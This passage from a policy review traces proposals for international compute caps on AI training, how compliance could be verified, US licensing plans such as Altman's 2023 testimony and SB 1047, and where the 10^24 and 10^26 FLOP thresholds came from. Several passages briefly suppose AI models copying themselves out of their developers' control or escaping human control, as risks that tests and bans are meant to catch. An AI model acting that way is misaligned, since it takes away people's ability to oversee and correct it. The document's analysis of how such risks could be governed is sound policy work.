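A compute cap avoids part of the problem because the inspector only has to count operations, not judge their purpose. But the inspector still needs some information about the work being done. A data centre that answers millions of users' questions can perform as many operations as one that trains a forbidden model, and an inspector who sees only the total cannot tell them apart.

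States have a similar reason to keep inspectors out. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the trade-off. A state has to be open enough to prove that it is complying, but that openness may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. With AI, a careless inspection could leak the model itself.

Baker's conclusion that secrecy would be manageable assumes that researchers will develop privacy-preserving methods, which the sceptics doubt. He had good evidence that states will let inspectors near their secrets, but it comes from inspections in which a piece of cloth was enough to hide those secrets.

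### Access in place of technology

Work since 2023 has added many details but has not closed this gap. Sastry and colleagues described a registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. They judged that some compute-based policies were already being piloted while others still needed fundamental research. They also recommended excluding small-scale computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy.

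*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides checking a cap into two jobs. Inspectors must establish where the AI chips are, and then that the known chips are not being used for a large training run. Many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but the report argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. That makes an early agreement look more feasible but politically harder, because states have to let foreign inspectors see more while the technology is immature. The first years of a treaty would therefore be the most intrusive.

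### Six layers of checking

The research organisation RAND and its partners published the most detailed plan, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. It drew on the existing literature and 18 interviews with experts. Baker, the lead author, had earlier studied the nuclear treaties, and two of his co-authors, Lennart Heim and Miles Brundage, had also worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues.

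Researchers proposed six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Keep protected traces of the chip's activity | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
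| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware nearby |
| Analog sensors | Estimate a site's total computation, for example from its power use | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Ready to set up, with uncertain results |
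| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies in their accounts | Precedents exist, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Look for violations and hidden sites | Already in use, but outsiders cannot easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around the three hardware layers until research and infrastructure had progressed substantially. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the fact that a state could start them now does not guarantee that they would work. A whistleblower programme, for example, needs someone who knows about the violation to be willing to talk, and that is least likely in the kind of state that other parties would worry about most.

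The sensor layer shows how hard the remaining research is. Suppose power readings suggest a site performed 5 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, while the jobs its operator declared add up to 4 × 10^24. The difference could be an undeclared training run or a 20 per cent error in the estimate. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, inspectors cannot tell whether an undeclared run reached it. Enforcing a low cap at a large site therefore requires very accurate estimates of how efficiently the chips were working, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. They also list the need for ways to detect code and data designed to fool an inspector who reruns part of a job, which is close to the forgery problem Shavit had left open two years earlier.

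Baker and colleagues were still hopeful overall, as they could outline a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified. Such outlines are weaker evidence than a working prototype, and they called for pilot programmes and for teams of experts to try to break the systems. They also proposed safeguards against abuse. For example, if a verification tool could also be used for enforcement, they suggested that several parties should have to approve any action.

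Arms control researchers have since looked to existing treaties for guidance. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre in Sweden, compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and expected that an AI treaty would need a hybrid of existing inspection systems. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) examined how to measure the intensity of verification, because some inspection tools are much stronger than others. A treaty that relies on access will need to specify how much is enough, and this work could help with that, though neither project supplies the missing hardware.

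Baker and colleagues limited their plan to uses of thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone. Training on 2,000 of the chips described earlier for two months, at 40 per cent utilisation, uses about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Drafters who set a cap well below that figure cannot rely on the six layers alone, because some of the runs they want to forbid would be too small for the system to cover.

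## What did caps borrow from domestic licensing plans?

While Shavit and Baker worked on how to measure training runs, politicians, companies and researchers in the United States were proposing that developers should need government permission to train or release the most capable models. Treaty drafters later included a similar rule for runs between a lower oversight threshold and the threshold above which training is banned. The evidence that anyone copied the domestic plans is patchy, although they look like a template for the treaties because they came first.

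### Altman asks the Senate for a licence

On 16 May 2023, seven weeks after the open letter, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself out of its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. His opening statement had suggested licensing both the development and the release of such models.

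Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way to define which models needed a licence, though it would have to move up or down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define them by capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. An agency could test for those capabilities before a model's release, but to license training it would have to rely on compute or on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

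Altman's adjustable threshold resembles Yudkowsky's falling ceiling, but a developer who crossed Altman's threshold would apply for permission instead of stopping. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, and that the models of the day, including OpenAI's own, did not need it.

The senators were pleased. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Subcommittee chairman Richard Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed with the approach and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. The third witness, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wanted AI products to be reviewed before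 wide release, as drugs are, and an agency that could recall them afterwards.

### A licence to release, and perhaps a licence to train

Two months later, 24 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies examined the options in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). They proposed that a developer might need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop it.

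The deployment licence follows the pharmaceutical model, in which a company may sell a drug only after testing it. The case for a development licence is that a model can pose risks before release. It could be stolen or leaked. Developers also try out models on small groups and use them internally, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some companies may never release a model and use it only to produce inventions that they sell.

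Licences for research are unusual but do exist. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it. Most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections. The paper suggests that an AI developer applying to train a model might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of safety incidents, and would assess the risks before starting.

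Anderljung and colleagues suggested penalties that could rise from public naming to fines, loss of the licence and exclusion from the market. They did not say which agency should impose them. They would require licences only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other rules looked inadequate. They thought applying such measures to the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

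The paper uses compute only as an initial filter for models that might be dangerous. An appendix gives 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold, but the paper says its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law. Its list of practices for future safety standards includes avoiding large jumps in capability between generations of models. A regulator that enforced this practice through licences would control the pace of development, which is closer to the limit on growth OpenAI mentioned in February 2023 than to a cap.

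### The senators' framework

In September 2023, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which is about a page long and covers far more than Altman had asked for. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A licence would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

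The body could audit applicants and take action against companies whose models caused harm, and victims could sue. The framework does not set fines or a compute threshold, and it does not specify whether a company could begin training before receiving a licence. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, read it as requiring companies to obtain a licence when developing such a model, and endorsed that provision in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*.

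Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress did not enact one. In 2024, four other senators suggested federal oversight of only the very largest models, aimed at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. They had not decided whether an agency or a coordinating body would carry it out, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office.

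### The Gladstone plan and its companion bill

The company Gladstone AI set out the most explicit plan for taking American rules abroad in *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report it prepared for the State Department. The report, dated 26 February 2024, carries a disclaimer that its views are not the government's.

As Claims Journal (2024) described it, the plan has four steps. The United States would first adopt interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. It would use the time gained to build up basic oversight. It would then establish a full legal regime with a new regulatory agency, and finally extend that regime to other countries.

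The report also contains numerical licensing thresholds. A commenter on the blog post *On the Gladstone Report*, apparently one of the report's authors, explained that these were only examples of how to calculate a consistent set. The field was changing so quickly that the authors preferred to give the regulator wide freedom to set the thresholds. Parties to a treaty cap want the opposite, a figure that no single party can quietly change.

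The Center for AI Policy published a model bill that March. According to the group's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the bill corresponds to the fourth line of effort in the Gladstone plan. It would create a permit system, a dedicated government office, AI hardware monitoring, new civil liability rules, and emergency powers. A critic said those powers would last six months. Green-Lowe replied for the group in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

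Gladstone AI and the Center for AI Policy both soon put less weight on permits. By June 2024, Gladstone was asking Congress in a guide to "explore" licensing, along with liability and whistleblower protections (Gladstone AI, 2024). In its list of model legislation, the Center for AI Policy introduced its 2025 successor bill as a set of testing requirements.

In August 2024, *Certified Safe* tried to work out the details of an approval system, which it said nobody had yet done. It named prominent people who already supported the idea, including Altman, the two senators and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND.

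### California's bill without a licence

California came closest to passing a law when its legislature approved SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would not have required an official to approve training runs, though opponents often discussed it as though it were a licensing scheme.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to be able to shut the model down completely. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the developer also had to publish how it would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would shut the model down, and file the same information with California's Attorney General.

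As computation gets cheaper, the cost condition in the definition exempts larger training runs. Suppose $100 million buys 10^26 operations when the law starts, and the price of computation halves every two years. After four years the same money buys 4 × 10^26 operations, so a run of 2 × 10^26 would cost $50 million and the law would no longer apply to it. California's threshold would in effect have risen as chips became cheaper, unless officials revised it, whereas Yudkowsky's ceiling would come down as algorithms improved. A rising threshold makes sense if the aim is to spare small companies, but it would defeat a cap meant to keep capabilities from advancing.

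SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were and be able to cut off a customer training an advanced model, according to a California Assembly analysis. The bill defined a large cluster as having a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 chips running at 10^15 operations per second each. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A smaller cluster could do the same run more slowly, and its operator would not have had to meet these requirements.

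The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. On a $100 million run, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter, supported the bill and stressed its limits. According to the institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), developers would face civil penalties only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and the legislature had removed the criminal penalties. A court could still order a company to fix a dangerous model before continuing to sell it.

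In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. National Law Review attributes the failure of such state bills to concerns about innovation.

| Plan | Permission needed for | Who decides | Sanctions include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Developing and releasing models above a capability threshold | A new federal agency | Loss of the licence |
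| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Wide deployment, perhaps also development | A government, agency unspecified | Fines, loss of the licence, exclusion from the market |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Developing models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses | An independent oversight body | Enforcement by that body, private lawsuits |
| Gladstone AI, February 2024 | Work above licensing thresholds that the regulator would set | A new federal agency | Liability, among the options put to Congress |
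| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Advanced AI that needs a permit | A new government office | Civil liability |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Nothing, but duties apply before training | The Attorney General and the courts enforce | Up to 10, then 30 per cent of compute cost |

### How would a licence work across borders?

At the 2023 hearing, Durbin pointed out that an American agency might control American companies but would have no authority over what reached Americans from abroad. Altman replied that the United States could set standards other countries would have to join, because of its power over the chip supply chain and the companies. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

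In August 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed extending a system of standards, licensing and liability to the whole world. States would set up an international organisation to certify countries whose regulators met agreed standards, and each country would license its own companies. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods that uncertified countries had made with AI, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

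Suppose a country has 12 developers that together train 40 large models a year. The international body would examine one national regulator and perhaps a sample of its decisions, not all 40 models. Fewer foreigners would see trade secrets, whose exposure made states reluctant to admit inspectors. This arrangement also gives a government that doesn't fear AI a reason to regulate, because its companies want to keep their export markets.

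But the scheme has two weak points. Customs officers cannot easily tell whether a manufacturer designed a car with a model from an uncertified country, so the import ban would depend on companies' paperwork. Trager and colleagues also designed the scheme for civilian AI, so a government could license companies properly while its army secretly trained a larger model. A compute cap meant to stop anyone from building superhuman AI has to close that gap, which is why Yudkowsky wanted his to bind militaries. Certification therefore suits the licensed tier of a treaty much better than the banned one.

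### Were the domestic plans a template?

Citations and shared authors document some of the links between domestic licensing plans and international proposals. Anderljung and colleagues cite the May 2023 hearing and quote Matheny's call for licensing in their discussion of licences. Trager was one of their paper's 24 authors, and his own paper on international certification appeared a month later, so the domestic and international proposals share at least one author. Shavit and Brundage, who both worked on checking compute, were also among the 24. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a treaty of its own, cites Trager's paper.

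The link between the Gladstone plan and the Center for AI Policy's bill is equally explicit, though the phrase "corresponds to" does not show which came first. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework does not cite anyone. The senators had heard Altman's testimony four months earlier, so they knew of his proposal, but other witnesses had also asked for an agency.

The evidence that the treaty drafts borrowed from domestic licensing plans is weaker. The November 2023 draft treaty includes a licensed tier beneath a ban, and in that tier, as in the domestic plans, a regulator checks a developer's precautions before a training run. This similarity is poor evidence of copying because the idea could have reached both the treaty and the plans from the same older industries. The American plans refer repeatedly to aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors.

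One campaign group, ControlAI, did credit existing industrial security and safety boards as the inspiration for its US policy brief. The brief proposed three kinds of licence, including one for training above 10^25 FLOP. Another ControlAI brief, written for use in any country, proposed turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that license developers and prohibit certain capabilities, such as unauthorised self-replication. This overlaps with Altman's earlier proposal to test for self-replication before deployment, though ControlAI named industrial boards as its inspiration.

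The domestic plans do seem to have helped indirectly, by making the idea of required permission familiar. Before the treaties were drafted, senators and the head of the best-known AI company had already said publicly that a developer might need permission. This did not help the case for the ban itself, because a licensing authority is meant to approve applicants who meet its standards, and the ban rests on the assumption that nobody can meet them yet.

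### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

The most common objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the regulator or benefit from its rules. Marcus, testifying beside Altman, warned the senators about it. He said rules could give the appearance of action while imposing so many burdens that only the large companies could comply.

Part of the problem is that a fixed application cost is a greater burden on companies with smaller training budgets. If an application costs $5 million in lawyers, audits and security, it adds 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but 25 per cent to a rival's $20 million run.

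Anderljung and colleagues point out that a regulator who understands the technology less well than the companies do will tend to depend on them. They recommend hiring experts, consulting a wide range of interest groups, rotating staff, making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, and subsidising small applicants. The senators' framework includes strict conflict-of-interest rules for the same reason. These measures address corruption and cost fairly well, but they do less about expertise, because the people best able to judge a frontier model mostly work for the companies that build one, and those companies can pay them more than a regulator can.

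Altman said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and a few other leading developers, leaving start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers (who let anyone download their models) largely free. A high compute threshold does this at first. But as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will gradually cover more of the smaller developers, and raising it to exempt them will also exempt more capable models.

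Open models are harder to fit into a licensing system than small companies are. Revoking a licence can stop a company from selling access to a model on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A regulator who wants revocation to work will therefore be reluctant to allow open release. In testimony that Anderljung and colleagues quote, Matheny wanted the government to have the power to stop the free sharing of models above a certain size. Licensing would then deliberately burden open models above the threshold, and its defenders should not promise that the burden would be slight.

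Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue instead that the rules should apply to large AI developers, not to particular models or uses. Small companies would be exempt however much compute any one of their models used. Licensing would still be possible, since Anderljung and colleagues had noted that a government could license either the company or the activity. But this approach suits a treaty poorly, because two rival states can agree on a compute threshold more easily than on which of each other's companies are large enough to count, and rules for companies might not cover government laboratories.

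The capture objection is weaker above the prohibition threshold, because a ban leaves no licences for a favoured company to obtain. The leading companies could still gain if they had trained their best models before the ban and the law let them keep selling those models. They would also have strong reason to lobby over where the threshold is set. Below the threshold, in the licensed tier, the objection applies in full.

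### Where American law stands in late 2026

The states have settled on disclosure. Bills in California, New York, Illinois and elsewhere focus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The federal government has meanwhile opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act drew on the failure of SB 1047, as the National Law Review reported when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The act takes effect in January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News (October 2026). Registration identifies developers to the state but does not give officials the power to refuse a training run.

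OpenAI's requests have changed too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the company's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which would adopt the main state rules nationally and override the states. The institute found that the blueprint was much more specific about overriding the states than about thresholds, measurement or the bodies that would assess models. The blueprint treats liability for severe harm as a single principle and leaves the government to work out the standard.

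Audits are therefore still only partly in place, and American law does not require developers to get permission to train a model. If the United States joined a treaty with a licensed tier, it would first have to create an authority to grant the licences, much as Altman suggested in 2023.

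## Where did the FLOP numbers come from?

Most of the domestic licensing plans left the threshold to a future regulator. A treaty cannot do that as easily, because rival states need to know what they are agreeing to forbid. During 2023, campaigners for a halt settled on a ban above 10^24 FLOP. Governments chose 10^25 or 10^26 for rules that only required information and precautions from developers. Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture wrote or co-wrote most of the early texts behind the campaigners' figure, but the reasons he and his co-authors gave for it are hard to defend.

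### Two thresholds without a figure

In 2023 the British government set up a £100 million Foundation Models Taskforce to work on AI safety. Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), published on 21 July, recommends two limits on the total computation in a training run. A developer whose run reached the lower "Frontier Threshold" would have to accept close monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. Runs that reached the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default.

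Conjecture did not think tests of finished models could do this job. Testers find only the abilities that their prompts bring out, so a clean result does not show that a model is safe. Banning only the release of a model would not stop the finished model from leaking.

The AI researcher David Dalrymple published a fuller set of rules on 22 July, using the same two threshold names. During any run above the Frontier threshold, inspectors would test the model at several points, using a fixed share of the run's computing power. They could pause the run if the model seemed too dangerous for the precautions in place. A developer could cross the Horizon threshold only if a supermajority of an expert board found its safety case convincing and every party to the rules agreed.

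Shared names link the two proposals, but their dates are only a day apart and don't show who had the idea first. Neither proposal gave a figure in FLOP.

### How 10^24 entered the drafts

In their August 2023 certification scheme, Trager and his colleagues suggested that regulation begin at 10^24 FLOP, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

In October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) suggested the same figure as the starting point for a ban. Their paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international institution that alone could train the most advanced models. In one footnote they repeated Conjecture's description of the two thresholds almost word for word, crediting both Conjecture and Dalrymple. Their reference list names Miotti as the author of Conjecture's advice, so this borrowing is certain. In another footnote they suggested 10^24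 FLOP as appropriate "given current levels of compute usage in frontier models" and cited a public database of training runs. They did not cite Trager's paper, and the match may well be a coincidence, since there are few round powers of ten to choose from.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) defended the same figure at greater length and renamed the pair the moratorium threshold and the danger threshold. In November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) included both in the second article of a draft treaty. The Moratorium Threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP and the Danger Threshold at 10^21 FLOP. Between the two, developers would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit developing, possessing or using a system for civilian or military purposes. Miotti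 calls both thresholds imperfect proxies for what a model can do, and he gives no reason for choosing 10^21.

### Does the case for 10^24 hold up?

Miotti and Wasil describe 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT", but ChatGPT has run on several models. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The model behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022 came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the description is reasonable for that version. But by October 2023 paying customers were using ChatGPT with GPT-4, which had taken about 20 times the computation the proposed cap would allow.

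The same estimate undermines the MAGIC paper's appeal to "current levels". A cap at the frontier of the time would have been about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The open letter had asked only for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but these drafters' cap of 10^24 FLOP was about 20 times stricter and would have prevented any company from training even another GPT-4.

Miotti and Wasil also rely on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when computers would match the human brain. They take his estimates to mean that human-level AI would arrive in the 2020s. It is hard to derive a training cap from this argument about timing, because Moravec estimated the brain's speed, at about 10^14 instructions per second, whereas a cap limits a total. Converting a speed into a total requires choosing a duration. A machine running at Moravec's speed for 30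 years, or about 10^9 seconds, would perform roughly 10^23 operations. Miotti and Wasil did not attempt this calculation, and it could not have singled out 10^24, because the result depends on the duration chosen and other estimates of the brain's speed differ from Moravec's by orders of magnitude.

Their next piece of evidence is that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. But GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the cap. Its score is a reason to worry about runs of that size, but not, without further argument, about runs of 10^24. They do argue that new algorithms keep making models more powerful for the same compute, but they don't say how much lower the cap should be to allow for this.

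A compute threshold that is too low delays safe work, and one that is too high lets dangerous work through. Miotti and Wasil seem to have reversed these risks, warning that if the threshold is too low, somebody could develop AGI outside the international institution, and that if it is too high, safe work would be delayed.

Their best point is that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. If so, the ban would barely affect most developers. That is a good reason to think the cap's burden would be acceptable, but it doesn't show whether a model slightly above the cap would be dangerous.

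### The numbers in the laws

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general threshold is about five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, so it probably applied to no model existing at the time. The order does not explain why it uses 10^26. The number may have come from Anderljung and colleagues, who had used it as their example of a threshold in July, but the order does not credit them.

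The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. Lawmakers justified using compute on the grounds that it roughly indicates capability, which is a reason to have a threshold but does not explain why they set it at 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was above the threshold.

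*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes such legal thresholds as precedents for the treaty proposals. This is unlikely to be true of the 10^24 ban. Hausenloy and colleagues published that figure more than two weeks before Biden signed his order, so they cannot have arrived at it by lowering the American threshold.

### Other campaigners, other numbers

Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* (TAISC), a blueprint from 2023, has two limits. Only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and not even the laboratory could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The review reports these figures, like Trager's, without giving a reason for them. It also mentions a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues to prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold, which is not defined by a number. Somebody would then have to judge the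 risk of a model that does not exist yet, and the phrase "more powerful" in the open letter had already raised the same difficulty.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) tried to turn that phrase into a rule. It counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if the model has over 10^12 parameters, takes over 10^25 FLOP to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Developers could train such a model only if they could guarantee its safety. GPT-4 itself probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the second test would classify it as more powerful than GPT-4.

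PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, and gives one billion parameters as an example. This threshold is very low. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with 10^9 parameters at the same ratio would take 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, a single chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second could finish the run in three and a half days.

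### MIRI's margin for error

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, arrived at the same ceiling as Miotti by a different argument. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training above a Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval and supervision for runs above a Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It would also limit further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect to 10^23 FLOP. By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so governments could not stop people from using them, but could try to stop people from modifying them heavily.

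MIRI explained its reasoning in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Its researchers would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can measure those in advance. They also see no way to calculate how much compute a superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) would need. Scaling laws predict how well a model will predict text, but a forecaster would still have to work out how that accuracy relates to a dangerous ability, such as automating AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay fixed, but both were improving rapidly. MIRI describes its threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins.

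MIRI responds to this ignorance by setting the cap low, below the compute used for models it regards as not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The largest runs used far more. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap.

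MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect in one to two years. It cited a finding that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year, though it suspected the recent trend was faster. At the cited rate, a developer with 10^24 FLOP could achieve after two years what would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. A two-year delay would therefore use up a factor of nine of the 500-fold margin. The remaining factor of about 55 allows for errors about algorithms or about where danger begins.

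Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off will see this precaution as a large sacrifice, because it rules out new models as capable as ones people already use. MIRI concedes that too low a threshold would forgo a huge amount of value. It accepts that loss because a dangerous model might be impossible to contain once it exists, whereas governments can raise a cap that turns out to be too strict. The argument is better than the one from 2023 because it doesn't depend on knowing how much compute makes a model dangerous. It also supports a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 nearly as well, and MIRI says it is not tied to its exact figures.

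The Monitored Threshold has a more practical basis. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues add that models trained with this much compute had so far appeared harmless. The same 16 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone willing to cheat for that long could therefore reach the cap on hardware that nobody inspects. MIRI thinks inspectors might notice such a long run, but admits that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

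MIRI deliberately gave little weight to ease of inspection, which would have favored higher numbers. Some of the runs MIRI would ban are too small for the RAND verification plan.

MIRI's explanation of its thresholds does not mention Miotti's draft. The shared figure of 10^24 is therefore a resemblance, with no sign of borrowing.

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Reason given for the figure |
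|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, August 2023 | 10^24 | Regulation under the certification scheme | None in the review |
| TAISC, 2023 | 10^23 | Only a joint laboratory may train | None in the review |
| | 2.5 × 10^25 | Nobody may train | None in the review |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | 10^24 | Only MAGIC may train | Compute used by frontier models of the time |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 | Developers report training and safety tests | None |
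| Miotti, November 2023 | 10^21 | Developers must show safeguards | None beyond compute as a proxy |
| | 10^24 | States ban development, possession and use | In *Taking control*: ChatGPT's size, Moravec, GPT-4's exam scores |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Developers test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Compute as a rough indicator of capability |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | 10^25 | Training only with guaranteed safety | Meant to identify models beyond GPT-4 |
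| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 10^22 | Advance approval and monitoring | Out of hobbyists' reach; models below it seem harmless |
| | 10^23, existing models | No further training | Prevents large modifications |
| | 10^24 | Nobody may train, apart from authorised exceptions | Margin for unknown danger and better algorithms |

### Why do the bans start lower than the reporting rules?

Biden's order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Miotti's and MIRI's proposals would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, 1 per cent of that threshold. Miotti's regulators would begin oversight at 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the American figure.

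Lawmakers wanted to hear from the few companies building the largest models and to leave everyone else alone. A threshold near or above the frontier does both. If a harmful model falls below the threshold, officials can still act after its release.

The people who drafted the bans, like Yudkowsky, did not expect a second chance if a model escaped human control, so they had to set the cap below the lowest level of compute at which they thought that might happen. They also had to allow for better algorithms, both before the treaty took effect and between revisions. They accepted banning some harmless models because they thought the alternative could be human extinction. Readers who think extinction is very unlikely have little reason to accept a ban at 10^24 FLOP, though they might still want a reporting rule.

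PauseAI is the exception among the campaigners. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP matches the one in the European law because PauseAI was still trying to set the limit at GPT-4's level, as the open letter had.

Scher and colleagues point out that states have accepted limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. MIRI's agreement would require less in one respect, because companies could keep running existing models that exceed its threshold. The 2023 draft was closer to the naval treaty, because its ban on possession and use, read literally, would have made GPT-4 illegal.

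Scher and colleagues also cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They argue that numerical limits are common in arms control because numbers prevent disputes over what a word means. This is a sound reason to set a number, and it applies to any number the parties can measure.

### Down, up, or by yearly review?

Nearly everyone who proposed a threshold expected to revise it, and the advocates of a ban mostly expected to lower it. Conjecture would reduce both of its thresholds as algorithms improved, but might relax the prohibition if researchers showed they could predict and control what AI systems do. Hausenloy and colleagues also wanted the threshold to fall, but warned that a compute threshold might stop working if advanced models became small and cheap enough to build.

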